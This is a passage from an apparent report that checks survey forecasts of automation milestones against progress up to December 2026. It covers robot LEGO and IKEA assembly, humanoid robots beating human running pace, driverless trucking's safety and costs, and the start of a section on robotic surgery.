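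The same university developed BrickGPT, a language model that designs LEGO structures from a written request. In *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (Pun, Deng and colleagues, 2025), two robot arms built some of its designs. Liu and colleagues then combined an improved BrickGPT with better robots, adding a small camera inside each tool and software to detect failures. In this work the software designs a model to suit the robots, whereas the survey task is to build a set that LEGO designed. Even so, only two-thirds of 36 requests led to a design that the robots could build. All the designs used just eight types of rectangular brick.

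Liu and colleagues tested the new robots on four models of 14 to 36 bricks. The robots completed all four without restarting, but when the system detected a failure, it paused until a person had fixed the problem. The earlier Carnegie Mellon system had to start again after every failure and finished three of its 14 attempts at the same models. Based on its average number of bricks per attempt, it placed about 210 bricks in total and failed 11 times, or about once every 19 bricks.

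*BrickCraft* comes closer to meeting the hardware requirement, since it uses a single commercial arm with a standard two-fingered gripper. However, it builds with Duplo, LEGO's range for toddlers, whose bricks are twice as long, wide and high as standard ones. Yu and colleagues trained the robot on 865 human demonstrations. The robot then attached a brick correctly in 86.25% of 240 trials and did about as well on new structures as on familiar ones. On seven longer builds, it completed over 80% of the steps on average but failed more often towards the end, probably because slightly loose connections added up. Each successful step took 15.5 seconds. At that pace, a 1,000-piece set would take a little over four hours, which the survey's wording would allow.

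Generalist's robot needed the least preparation. A person builds a small structure and the robot copies it using a single learned policy, with no software written specially for the task. But the company had tested it only on structures of three bricks of the same shape, each in one of four colours. By the company's count, these allow 99,840 combinations, though each structure needs only three correct placements. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a later model that can learn a new task from one demonstration, although the tasks are still "simple and short-horizon".

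| Work | Physical builds | Result | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Up to 47 pieces | 3 of 14 attempts in a later test on four models | Assembly order, brick positions, predefined skills, special tool |
| Liu and colleagues | 14 to 36 bricks | 4 of 4 models, with human repairs allowed | Predefined skills, special tool, repairs |
| Generalist | 3 bricks | Shown on video | A finished model to copy |
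| Yu and colleagues | Single steps and seven longer Duplo builds | 86.25% of single steps | Digital design, sorted bricks, first brick placed by hand |

The robots that received the most help built the biggest models, and the one that received the least built the smallest. In *WorkBenchMark*, Ma, Swoboda and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they directly compared learned policies with their own system, which combined image recognition with explicit planning, on 400 Duplo tasks. Their system did better at every level of difficulty, especially on long builds. Planning works well when the software has descriptions of the parts and the goal, but a new set may contain pieces that nobody has described to it.

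*JARVIS* gave its AI models ready-made skills for gripping and placing bricks but left the reading and planning to them. The best overall score was 17.4 out of 100, even though a brick counted as placed if it ended up within five centimetres of its target, which is more than the length of a standard eight-stud brick. The three best models averaged 40 on tasks with one or two new bricks and a small existing structure, and about 4 on tasks with six or more new bricks and a large structure.

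### How errors compound

Suppose a robot attaches each LEGO piece correctly 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and one mistake ruins the set. Its chance of finishing a 20-piece toy car is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For a success rate *p* per piece and a set of *n* pieces, the chance is *pⁿ*. The same robot would finish a 100-piece set 37% of the time and a 1,000-piece set about once in 23,000 attempts.

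| Success per piece | 20 pieces | 100 pieces | 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.25% (*BrickCraft*, single steps) | 5% | Under 0.0001% | Practically zero |
| 95% (roughly the earlier Carnegie Mellon system) | 36% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

The robot's chance of finishing a set also depends on whether the 99% success rate applies to each piece or to each step in placing it. If the robot has to pick the right piece, line it up and press it into place, and does each step correctly 99% of the time, its success rate per piece is only about 97%. Its chance of finishing the 20-piece car then falls from 82% to 55%.

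Generalist's GEN-1 reached 99% reliability on some complete tasks in April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). That is impressive for folding a box, where a failure affects only one box. A robot that was just as reliable with each piece of a large LEGO set would still make about ten mistakes per 1,000 pieces.

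People also make mistakes with large sets, but they usually notice and take a few bricks apart to fix them. If a robot that placed each piece correctly 99% of the time could repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate would rise to 99.9% per piece, and its chance of finishing a 1,000-piece set would rise from 0.004% to 37%. Better repair could therefore help as much as making a tenth as many mistakes, so the poor recovery results in *JARVIS* are particularly important.

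The formula is only a rough guide because mistakes aren't always fatal and aren't independent of each other. In one of the longer *BrickCraft* builds, the robot often failed early but could still complete most of the later steps, which would leave the LEGO set unfinished, with a brick missing. A loose connection makes later failures more likely, so a long build may go worse than the success rate for single steps suggests.

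### Furniture as a practical test

Flat-pack furniture poses a similar problem with fewer and larger parts. In the best-known attempt, in 2018, Francisco Suárez-Ruiz, Xian Zhou and Quang-Cuong Pham at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had two industrial arms assemble the frame of an IKEA Stefan chair. The arms had ordinary grippers, force sensors and a 3D camera. Planning the movements took about 11 minutes, and assembling the frame took nine. But the researchers had programmed the order of the steps themselves, so the robot did not need to read the manual.

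More recent work has concentrated on reading the manual. In 2025 Chenrui Tie and colleagues presented Manual2Skill, which uses an AI model to turn the manual's pictures into a graph of how the parts fit together. According to *JARVIS*, a trained network then estimates each part's position, and a conventional motion planner plans the arm's movements. A follow-up, Manual2Skill++, added explicit rules for how connectors fit. *JARVIS* notes that many systems for reading manuals stop before any physical assembly, and that the rest often rely on control software that people designed in advance. Reading the manual has thus become more automated than the physical assembly.

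*RoboBuilder* (Bhat, Uy and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a recent general-purpose model, on 15 simulated assemblies in which it controlled the robot arm itself. Nearly all were IKEA chairs, tables and other furniture. The model received drawings with exact measurements, which are more precise than an IKEA manual, and could write its own software tools. It attached every part in seven of the 15 assemblies, but only one assembly, a Mammut children's table, had every part within a centimetre of its proper place.

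One of the seven was a Stefan chair, the model used in the Singapore experiment. GPT-6 Astra attached both of the required parts, but they were 16 millimetres out of place on average. On a real chair, a dowel that far from its hole would not go in. In the simulation, a part could stay attached because the software fixed it in place once it made enough contact. The software also enforced the correct order and could reset the arm without disturbing the parts. Even with this help, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 107 minutes per assembly.

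Bhat and colleagues also tested the model on 280 single placements. With written instructions alone, it put 48% of the parts within a centimetre of the target but only 1.8% within a millimetre. Its best result at one millimetre was 5.7%, with extra software tools. When they repeated two of the longer assemblies with 3D-printed parts and a real robot arm, the model attached all the pegs of the Mammut table, but unevenly, and failed to assemble the other object.

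The 2019 survey's IKEA chair milestone had not been met by December 2026, weeks before its 50% date. The Singapore robot doesn't count because people gave it the order of the steps instead of having it work from the manual. None of the newer systems meets the milestone's wording either.

### The verdict on LEGO

The LEGO milestone was not met by its late-2024 date or by December 2026. Current robots fall short on all three demands. The largest physical build had 47 pieces, less than a hundredth as many as the Taj Mahal set. The robots that assembled more than a few standard bricks started from a digital plan, with the bricks in known positions, and used tools made for LEGO. Even if those tools counted as ordinary hardware, the robots would still fail the other two demands.

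Public demonstrations reveal less about what labs could do here than they do for laundry, because a machine that folds clothes could earn a lot of money, while few people would pay for a robot to build a toy they bought for the fun of building it. A rich lab might therefore be able to do better than anyone has shown. But to have even odds of finishing the Taj Mahal, a robot could average no more than one unrepaired mistake per 8,500 pieces or so. The earlier Carnegie Mellon system failed once in 19, with help that the survey's wording rules out. It is unlikely that any lab could have closed that gap within a year, so the task was probably not yet feasible under the survey's definition either.

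## Running five kilometres faster than the best human runners

Running, unlike laundry and LEGO, has not lagged behind its forecast. In 2016, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets by early 2028. In April 2026, a robot in Beijing ran more than four times that distance at a faster pace than the human 5 km record.

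The robot ran a half-marathon in a separate lane from the human runners, and nobody has yet entered a robot in a 5 km race against elite athletes. Whether the task has been achieved therefore depends on whether a longer race can count in place of the 5 km race in the survey question.

### Two half-marathons in Beijing

Beijing E-Town, a technology district in the south of the city, first let robots take part in its half-marathon in April 2025. The rules were lenient, allowing a robot to find its own way, follow along or run under an engineer's remote control, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025). Aid stations stocked batteries and tools, and support vehicles along the route helped with repairs. Teams could also change batteries or send in a backup robot, for which TechNode (2025) reported a ten-minute penalty.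 The course included gravel, grass and nine-degree slopes.

Six of the 21 robots finished, and Fortune counted four within the four-hour limit. One robot fell at the starting line and another's head fell off. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds. Smithsonian magazine reported that it fell once and needed three battery changes. iRunFar (2026) describes it as remotely controlled. Even at its top speed of 12 km/h, it would have needed 25 minutes to run 5 km, about twice as long as a world-class runner.

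More than 100 teams entered the second race, on 19 April 2026. About 40% of the robots steered themselves, and people controlled the rest remotely, according to PBS NewsHour's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The organisers favoured self-steering robots by multiplying the times of remotely controlled ones by 1.2 (CGTN, 2026). A remotely controlled robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor finished in 48:19, but its weighted time was 57:59, so the title went to another Honor robot, which had steered itself and finished in 50:26. Self-steering Honor robots also took second and third place, in about 51 and 53 minutes.

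All these times beat the human half-marathon record, then 57:20. Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia has since lowered it to 56:51, according to World Athletics' *Ratified*. The winning robot was still more than six minutes faster than that. In the last stretch, the robot hit a barricade and fell, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026).

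### The pace over five kilometres

The winning robot ran the half marathon (21.0975 km) in 50:26, an average of 143.4 seconds per kilometre. At that pace, it would cover 5 km in 11:57, which is 52 seconds faster than the human road record at the time, Berihu Aregawi's 12:49 (World Athletics' *Gressier threatens world 5km record, Ngetich runs 28:58 10km in Lille* (2026)). It would also have won the 2026 world championship race by almost a minute. Dawit Seare's winning time was 12:56 (World Athletics' *Seare outkicks Ingebrigtsen to claim world 5km title in Copenhagen* (2026)).

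A half-marathon contains four consecutive 5 km stretches, with about a kilometre left over. If the robot had taken 12:37 or more for each stretch, it would have needed at least 50:28 before starting the last kilometre. So even if its pace was uneven, it must have run at least one stretch in under 12:37, which is 12 seconds faster than the human record.

If the robot fell somewhere in the last 6 km, it had very probably already run 5 km at better than record pace before it needed any help. Had it run each of the first three 5 km stretches no faster than Aregawi's record, it would have had at most 11:59 left for the final 6.1 km, or at most 1:58 per kilometre, including the time it spent on the ground.

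| Run | Time | Average per km | 5 km at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot half-marathon, April 2025, winner | 2:40:42 | 7:37 | 38:05 |
| Robot half-marathon, April 2026, self-steering winner | 50:26 | 2:23 | 11:57 |
| Robot half-marathon, April 2026, remotely controlled | 48:19 | 2:17 | 11:27 |
| Robot 1,500 m, August 2026, winner | 2:21.64 | 1:34 | 7:52 |
| Human half-marathon record in April 2026 | 57:20 | 2:43 | 13:35 |
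| Human 5 km road record in April 2026 | 12:49 | 2:34 | 12:49 |
| Human 1,500 m record | 3:26 | 2:17 | 11:27 |

The remotely controlled robot ran the whole half-marathon at almost exactly the pace of the human record for 1,500 metres.

### Track records in August 2026

Robots became faster still over the next four months. The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place that August in a Beijing speed-skating hall, and Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) gives the winning time over 1,500 metres as 2:21.64, down from 6:34.40 a year earlier. *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2:30.22 for Honor's Lightning, the model that had won the half-marathon. The two figures may come from different races, but both beat the human record by about a minute. Sun and colleagues also report a 400-metre time of 38.15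 seconds, against a human record of 43.03. A new version of Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58.

The reported record-beating times are correct, but they are not official records, because the robots competed in their own categories and under their own conditions, as Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out. They are also weaker evidence on the survey's question than the half-marathon, because an indoor track differs from a city street and a robot that can run 1,500 metres at full power may overheat before it reaches 5 km. The table's 7:52 is therefore only the time a robot would take to run 5 km if it could keep up its 1,500-metre pace.

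The sprints also exposed weaknesses in starting and stopping. In AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), the exercise scientist Iain Hunter estimates that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds ahead of Tiangong Ultra, which starts upright and without blocks. At the finish, the robot could not stop in time and ran into a padded wall. A two-second delay at the start is a large loss over 100 metres but would use up little of a 52-second lead over 5 km.

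### Learning to run in simulation

Developers usually teach a robot to run by reinforcement learning in a simulator, a computer model of the robot and the ground. They enter the length and weight of each part, the range of each joint and the strength of each motor. As in the folding robots, a neural network sends commands to the joints, but here its inputs include the tilt of the body and the robot's target speed and direction.

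At first the simulated robot falls over almost immediately. After every step in time, the program calculates a reward, which in simplified form might be

*r* = *a* × (forward speed) − *b* × Σ*τᵢ*² − *c* × (fall)

Here *τᵢ* is the torque, or turning force, at joint *i*, and the last term is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise. The developers choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. The learning algorithm tries small variations in the commands and adjusts the network to make variations followed by a higher total reward more likely. Since many copies of the robot can practise at once and a fall breaks nothing, the network can get far more practice than a real robot could.

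The developers don't need to specify how the robot should move, and the gait that emerges may surprise them. One small Tiangong robot won a 400-metre race at the August games with its hands held up near its face. Han Gang, who works on the robot's motion control, told Global Times that its engineers had started from a human arm swing (*Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'*, 2026). But fast arm swings heat the shoulder joints and use a lot of energy, and many rounds of simulated practice produced a posture that avoided them. The second term in the formula above would have this effect.

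Engineers then transfer the network to the real robot, where a gait that depends on details of the simulation may fail. Real motors respond with a slight delay, for example, and real ground is more or less slippery than simulated ground. Engineers often vary such properties at random during training, because a network that can run with heavy and light legs, on slippery and rough ground, is more likely to cope with real conditions. They then test the robot on a track and correct the simulation where it differs from the robot's behaviour.

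A network trained this way controls balance and stride but doesn't choose the route. A person can supply the direction and speed for a remotely controlled robot, but a self-steering robot has to work them out from its sensors. According to iRunFar, Lightning appears to have a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, in place of a head. Running a marked course is also more predictable than handling cloth because the finish line does not change shape, as Fung remarked in Robohub.

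### Motors and heat

Better software would have made little difference without better hardware. Guo Yijie, who leads technical work on Tiangong Ultra, credited its progress to joints with more torque and speed, more reliable circuit boards, and batteries that deliver more power at once. The developers also redesigned the torso and waist to save weight.

The new Tiangong Ultra runs with shorter, quicker steps than a human sprinter. Bolt covered 100 metres in 41 steps, or about 4.3 a second. AsiaOne reports that the robot took more than 50 when it first beat Bolt's time, which is over five a second. An electric motor can turn a joint directly, whereas a muscle has to pull on a bone and then lengthen again. Motors also don't tire like muscles, and the robot held its top speed to the end of the race, while even the best sprinters slow down over the last 20 metres.

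Over longer distances, the main problem is heat. An electric motor's torque rises roughly in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times as much heat. A 100-metre sprint ends before much heat builds up, but in a half-marathon the motors run for most of an hour. Han singled out the hip joints as a concern.

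The 2025 winner cooled its joints with air. Honor drew on technology from its phone business and gave Lightning a liquid cooling system that moves more than four litres a minute, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). The robot's legs are about 95 cm long and modelled on those of elite runners.

Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the 2026 result reflects Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any major scientific advance. He may well be right, but this does not affect the milestone, which concerned whether a robot could win, regardless of how much its software contributed.

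### Whether a half-marathon counts

The extra distance makes the result more convincing. A robot that can hold its pace for 21 km can hold it for 5 km, where its joints have less time to heat up and it needs less than a quarter of the energy. Battery changes should not be an obstacle either, since even the 2025 winner used only four batteries for the whole course, roughly one for every 5 km.

The robots and humans ran parallel courses of equal length on ordinary pavement, which is close enough to a "race through city streets". The separate lane meant that the robots did not have to weave through a crowd of human runners, but road races for people also take place on closed streets, and the survey did not mention traffic or pedestrians. The robots shared their lane with each other, and the winner's collision shows that steering was still imperfect.

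A person did part of the task by remote control in the 48:19 run, which would be a more serious objection if the case rested on that run. The robot that ran 50:26 steered itself. All three self-steering robots on the podium finished the half-marathon in under 54:05, the time that matches human record pace for 5 km.

The last difficulty is the word "beat", which could be taken to require a 5 km race against Aregawi or Seare. The robot has beaten the best runners only in a comparison of times, since the fastest man in the human race at E-Town finished in 1:07:47, far slower than the world's best. However, the survey asked when the task would be feasible, and a robot that has already run the distance at a faster pace lacks only the opportunity to race them.

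The milestone was met on 19 April 2026, almost two years before its 50% date. The task probably became feasible earlier. Honor said after the race that it had been making humanoid robots for only a year. If so, the task was already feasible by the survey's test in spring 2025, when the best robot in Beijing was averaging 38 minutes per 5 km, and the forecast was nearly three years too late.

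## Driving a truck for a living

The combined forecast from 2016 gave 2027 as the 50% date for truck driving, which makes it the next such date to arrive. Self-driving trucks have carried freight on Texas motorways since 2025, but they do only part of a truck driver's job, and so far only on a few routes in the southern United States.

Respondents from different parts of the world agreed more about truck drivers than about surgeons or retail salespeople. Counting from mid-2016, Grace and colleagues give a median of 10.2 years (summer 2026) for people who took their first degree in Asia, 10.6 years (the start of 2027) for North America and 13.2 years (summer 2029) for Europe. The medians for Asia and North America were about five months apart, compared with almost ten years for surgeons. Companies were already testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2016, which probably gave respondents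 everywhere the same basis for their predictions.

### The job beyond the wheel

In the abstract of the 2017 paper, this milestone is called "driving a truck", but the survey question covered the whole occupation, and driving is only part of the work. Before setting off, a driver walks round the truck to check its tyres, brakes and lights. If the load is strapped to an open trailer, US rules require the driver to check it again within the first 50 miles. If a tyre bursts on the way, the driver has ten minutes to set out warning triangles behind the truck, which a truck with nobody on board can't do. At the destination, the driver has to reverse a long trailer up to a loading dock and deal with the warehouse staff.

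Companies have mostly left these tasks to people at each end of the route. Aurora, the company furthest ahead in the United States, began with runs between freight terminals. It planned to start driving to customers' own sites in 2026, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Evercore ISI's Autonomous, ADAS & AI Forum summary* (2026). This avoids a transfer at the terminal, but someone still has to inspect the truck and connect the trailer.

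*Driverless trucks move beyond trials* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Aurora's competitor Kodiak plans to run 219 miles of a 292-mile IKEA delivery route between Houston and the Dallas area without a driver. A person would have to drive the remaining quarter.

Local delivery is harder to automate than long-distance haulage. A driver who supplies shops may spend much of the day reversing into narrow yards, moving pallets and getting signatures. The driving is also less predictable, with more junctions, pedestrians and badly parked cars per mile than on a motorway. If "truck driver" includes local delivery drivers, a machine that drove perfectly would still fail the survey's test unless other machines could handle the goods.

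### What Aurora's trucks have done

Aurora's trucks navigate with cameras, radar and lidar. They operate at what US regulators call Level 4, which means the system does all the driving, but only in places and conditions its developers have approved. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, used to be chief technology officer of the Google project that became Waymo, the driverless taxi company.

Aurora's driverless service began in spring 2025 between Dallas and Houston. By October 2025 it had five trucks in regular service and had added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, according to Arizona Technology Council's *Aurora expands driverless trucking service*. By February 2026 it had ten routes across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Its total driverless distance rose from over 100,000 miles in October 2025 to 250,000 in January 2026. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks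 in 2026*, gives 440,000 miles by June, and Nordqvist reports more than 500,000 by early October.

Trucks described as "driverless" have sometimes had people aboard. For most of the first year, an observer rode in the cab at the request of one of Aurora's partners. In AllMind's *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, Aurora said its next fleet would run without one. That fleet entered service in July 2026, but Nordqvist notes that roadside-assistance staff sometimes still rode in a rear seat. Because these staff neither drove nor supervised, their presence matters more for judging the cost than for judging the software.

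The fleet must have been very small in practice. Aurora says its trucks for some customers run at a rate of over 225,000 miles a year, or about 56,000 miles a quarter. If the fleet's driverless total in late September was only a little over 500,000 miles, it had added about as many miles since June as one truck would at that rate. Even if the total was 600,000, three trucks could have driven the added miles.

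Aurora aims to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. That would be a large increase, but manufacturing capacity would not necessarily prevent it. In a conference call reported by the Arizona Technology Council, Urmson said he expected manufacturers to produce about 20 trucks a week from the third quarter. At that rate, 200 trucks would take ten weeks. The freight company Hirschbach Motor Lines plans to add 500 Aurora-equipped trucks in 2027 and 2028.

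### Kodiak and other operators

Kodiak has more trucks working without drivers than Aurora had in 2025, but in a much more limited setting. At the end of June 2026, 35 of them were hauling for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. Mines use driverless trucks similarly. In May 2025 the Chinese power company Huaneng put 100 to work at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Operators of industrial sites can keep other traffic away from the trucks and send them over the same few roads all day, so these fleets provide good evidence about cost and reliability but little about motorway driving.

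In September 2026 Kodiak's trucks still carried a safety observer on the motorway, but they were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports. The company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. Kodiak AI (2026) put the readiness of its safety case at 93% that month. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by tests and other evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The last few per cent may take disproportionately long. On 1 December Kodiak was still approaching its motorway launch, according to Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026).

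In October 2026 the truck maker Volvo and the software company Waabi also began carrying customers' freight between Dallas and Houston (WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026)). Several companies have chosen the same 240 miles of Interstate 45. *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Esther Fung, 2026) describes this stretch of Texas as flat and straight. A busy road like this is a sensible place to start a business, but it is an easy test of whether a machine can replace truck drivers in general.

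### Rain, fog and snow

Bad weather limited Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, according to Phoenix Chamber's *Aurora triples driverless network to 10 routes* (2026). Rain and fog scatter a lidar's laser light and blur camera images, and a wet road lengthens a truck's stopping distance. Human drivers also slow down or stop in bad weather, but few could keep a job if it limited their driving that often.

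Aurora has since approved its software for night, rain and fog, which should reduce those interruptions considerably. Snow and ice are a different problem because snow can hide lane markings and the edge of the road, and a truck with a trailer may jackknife on ice. Aurora is expanding first across the Sun Belt, the southern United States, where both are rare. It aims to cover most of the country by 2030. On that schedule, its trucks will not be able to work everywhere American truck drivers do until about three years after the forecast's date.

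### How safe the trucks are

In February 2026 Aurora reported no collisions attributed to its driving system in 250,000 miles. That is encouraging, but a human driver would probably have had none over the same distance either. Large trucks in the United States are involved in an injury crash roughly once every 3 million miles. If crashes happen independently, an ordinary truck would have about a 92% chance of covering 250,000 miles without an injury crash (e^(−250,000/3,000,000) ≈ 0.92).

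The same formula gives the mileage needed for convincing evidence. A truck of only average safety would have a 5% chance of covering 9 million miles without an injury crash. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 225,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in about ten weeks, so strong evidence on injury crashes could arrive during 2027. Fatal crashes are rarer, at roughly one per 60 million miles, so the equivalent test would take the same fleet four years. Both tests should compare the trucks with human drivers on the same motorways, because motorways are safer per mile than most roads.

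Driverless taxis have a much longer record. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The distance is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the result makes it quite credible that software can drive more safely than people. But most of those miles were driven by cars on city streets, and a loaded truck can weigh twenty times as much as a car and needs much more room to stop.

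Waymo's trouble on freeways is more relevant to trucks. On 11 November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, then paused its freeway rides nationwide. A construction zone requires a driver to ignore the painted lanes, follow cones that may have been moved an hour earlier and obey a person waving a flag. Truck routes have many such zones, and a truck that enters a closed lane by mistake can't easily turn round. A system can therefore crash rarely on average and still make mistakes that the police will not tolerate.

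The same evidence is relevant to the 2019 survey's milestone of driving better than the median human in a wide range of conditions. The survey's 50% date for this milestone is late 2027. The median driver is probably safer than the average one, because a minority of bad drivers cause a large share of crashes, but an 82% reduction is large enough to allow for that difference. The milestone is disputed because Waymo's cars appear to meet the safety standard in the cities they serve, but their freeway problems make it hard to call the range of conditions wide.

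### Whether a machine is cheaper

The survey's other requirement is that machines cost less than human workers. Aurora currently sells complete freight transport, supplying and insuring the truck, and aims to charge more than $2 a mile, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). From 2027 it plans to move customers to a subscription, under which they would buy their own trucks and pay at least $0.85 a mile for the driving system. Aurora puts the cost of a human driver at roughly $1 a mile, according to MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Touts 250K Incident-Free Driverless Miles, Targets 200+ Trucks in 2026*.

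That dollar is higher than wages alone would suggest. According to official figures cited by Nordqvist, the United States had nearly 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2025, and their mean wage was $59,710. For a driver covering 100,000 miles a year, that wage comes to about $0.60 a mile, before benefits, recruitment and the employer's other costs. If wages were the only expense, the subscription would cost more than the driver it replaced.

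The stronger economic argument is that a driverless truck doesn't have to stop for a driver to rest. US rules allow a driver up to 11 hours at the wheel, within a 14-hour window, before a 10-hour rest. Aurora's planned route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles. At an average of 60 miles an hour, a driverless truck would take about 17 hours, while a lone driver would need at least 27 hours including the rest. Two drivers taking turns could make the trip as fast as a driverless truck, but the haulier would have to pay both.

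Nordqvist illustrates the saving with a truck that has fixed costs of $50,000 a year. These come to $0.50 a mile if the truck drives 100,000 miles in a year and $0.25 if it drives 200,000. The table combines this example with Aurora's minimum subscription price and the two estimates of what a human driver costs. It leaves out fuel, tyres and repairs.

| Cost per mile | Human driver, wage only | Human driver, Aurora's figure | Aurora subscription |
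|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | $0.60 | $1.00 | $0.85 |
| Fixed cost of the truck | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Total | $1.10 | $1.50 | $1.10 |

A driverless truck costs the same to run as one with a driver if the driver costs only the average wage, and $0.40 a mile less using Aurora's figure. The real saving is probably between the two, which would make the driverless truck cheaper on long routes with enough paying loads in both directions. It loses most of this advantage on short routes, where it spends much of its time waiting at docks. The haulier may also have to pay people to drive the last few miles and inspect the truck.

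These are target prices, though, and Aurora could charge less than the service costs to run. It lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million. Most of such a loss goes on developing the technology and preparing to expand, so dividing it by miles driven would greatly exaggerate the cost of a trip. For the same reason, the accounts do not yet show whether a driverless mile is cheaper. The revenue probably came mainly from supervised trips, because $2 million pays for a million miles at $2 a mile, and the trucks covered fewer than 200,000 driverless miles between January and June.

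Aurora expects its second-generation hardware to cost less than half as much as the first. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports that the hardware is designed to last a million miles, or about four and a half years at Aurora's stated rate of use. If both figures prove accurate in service, driverless trucks could meet the cost condition on long southern routes before the end of 2027.

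### Law and adoption

Driverless trucks are absent from some places for legal reasons. California issued its first permits for testing heavy autonomous trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). If the union wins, driverless trucks may stay out of the state for years, though such barriers don't count under the survey's test.

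Adoption is also likely to be slow. Jain and Rajput (2026) report that analysts expected Aurora to have 12,248 trucks by 2030, while the company hopes for more than 30,000. If 30,000 trucks each ran 225,000 miles a year, they would replace the mileage of about 67,500 drivers at 100,000 miles each, or about 3% of the 2.1 million drivers. The occupation could therefore be fully automatable while nearly everyone in it still had a job.

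However, neither law nor slow adoption explains the limits on weather, or why people still inspect the trucks, secure the loads and drive part of the IKEA route. Aurora has had permission to operate in Texas since it started, and it has strong commercial reasons to remove these costs if it can. Fung reports that the trucks also cannot sound their horns on their own, although this is presumably easy to fix.

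### The chances by the end of 2027

The milestone was not met by December 2026. The chance of meeting it by the end of 2027 depends mostly on how much of a truck driver's job is included.

If "truck driver" means driving between depots on southern motorways, the chance is perhaps two in three. Self-driving trucks already do this, and in 2027 they should drive enough miles for their safety and cost to be compared with those of human drivers. The main risks are a serious crash or a long delay in expanding the fleet. If it means driving wherever and whenever American truck drivers now do, including in snow, on city streets and through construction zones, the chance is closer to one in ten, because a company would have to move about three years ahead of Aurora's schedule.

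The survey's test most naturally covers the whole occupation, and on that reading the chance is probably below 5%. Machines would also have to inspect trucks, fasten loads, deal with breakdowns and deliver goods, all for less than people cost. Much of that work involves handling objects in varied and dirty surroundings, and no company has shown a truck and a robot doing it together. Even the European respondents' date of 2029 looks early.

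## Working as a surgeon

No machine had met the surgeon milestone by December 2026, but it was not yet overdue. The combined forecast from 2016 gives a 50% chance of meeting it by 2053, about 26 years after its date for truck drivers, and the 2022 and 2023 surveys give later dates. Grace and colleagues report medians of 31.4 years (late 2047) for respondents who took their first degree in Asia, 41.0 years (mid-2057) for North America and 46.4 years (late 2062) for Europe.

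Surgeon is an occupation, so a machine would have to do the whole job unaided, better and more cheaply than a person. In 2023 Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any part of a job where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, so a patient's preference for a human surgeon would not count against the machine.

### Robots under a surgeon's control

Surgeons use robots in millions of operations a year, but nearly all of these robots only copy the surgeon's movements. The best known is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console, watches video from a camera inside the patient and moves two hand controls. Instruments on the robot's arms repeat the movements on a smaller scale. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 3.15 million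 da Vinci procedures in 2025, all of which count as performed by human surgeons under the survey's test.

Teleoperation caught on because it eases a mechanical problem in keyhole surgery. A straight instrument that enters the abdomen through a narrow tube can tilt in two directions, turn, and slide in or out, but its tip can't bend. Many robotic instruments have a small wrist beyond the tube, which restores much of the freedom of movement that surgeons have in open surgery, and it does so without leaving any decision to software.

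*US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery* (Li, 2026) reports that an American team removed the gallbladders of two live pigs with fairly cheap commercial humanoid robots holding hand-operated instruments. People controlled the robots throughout, although the headline of ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) could suggest that they worked alone.

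### Levels of autonomy

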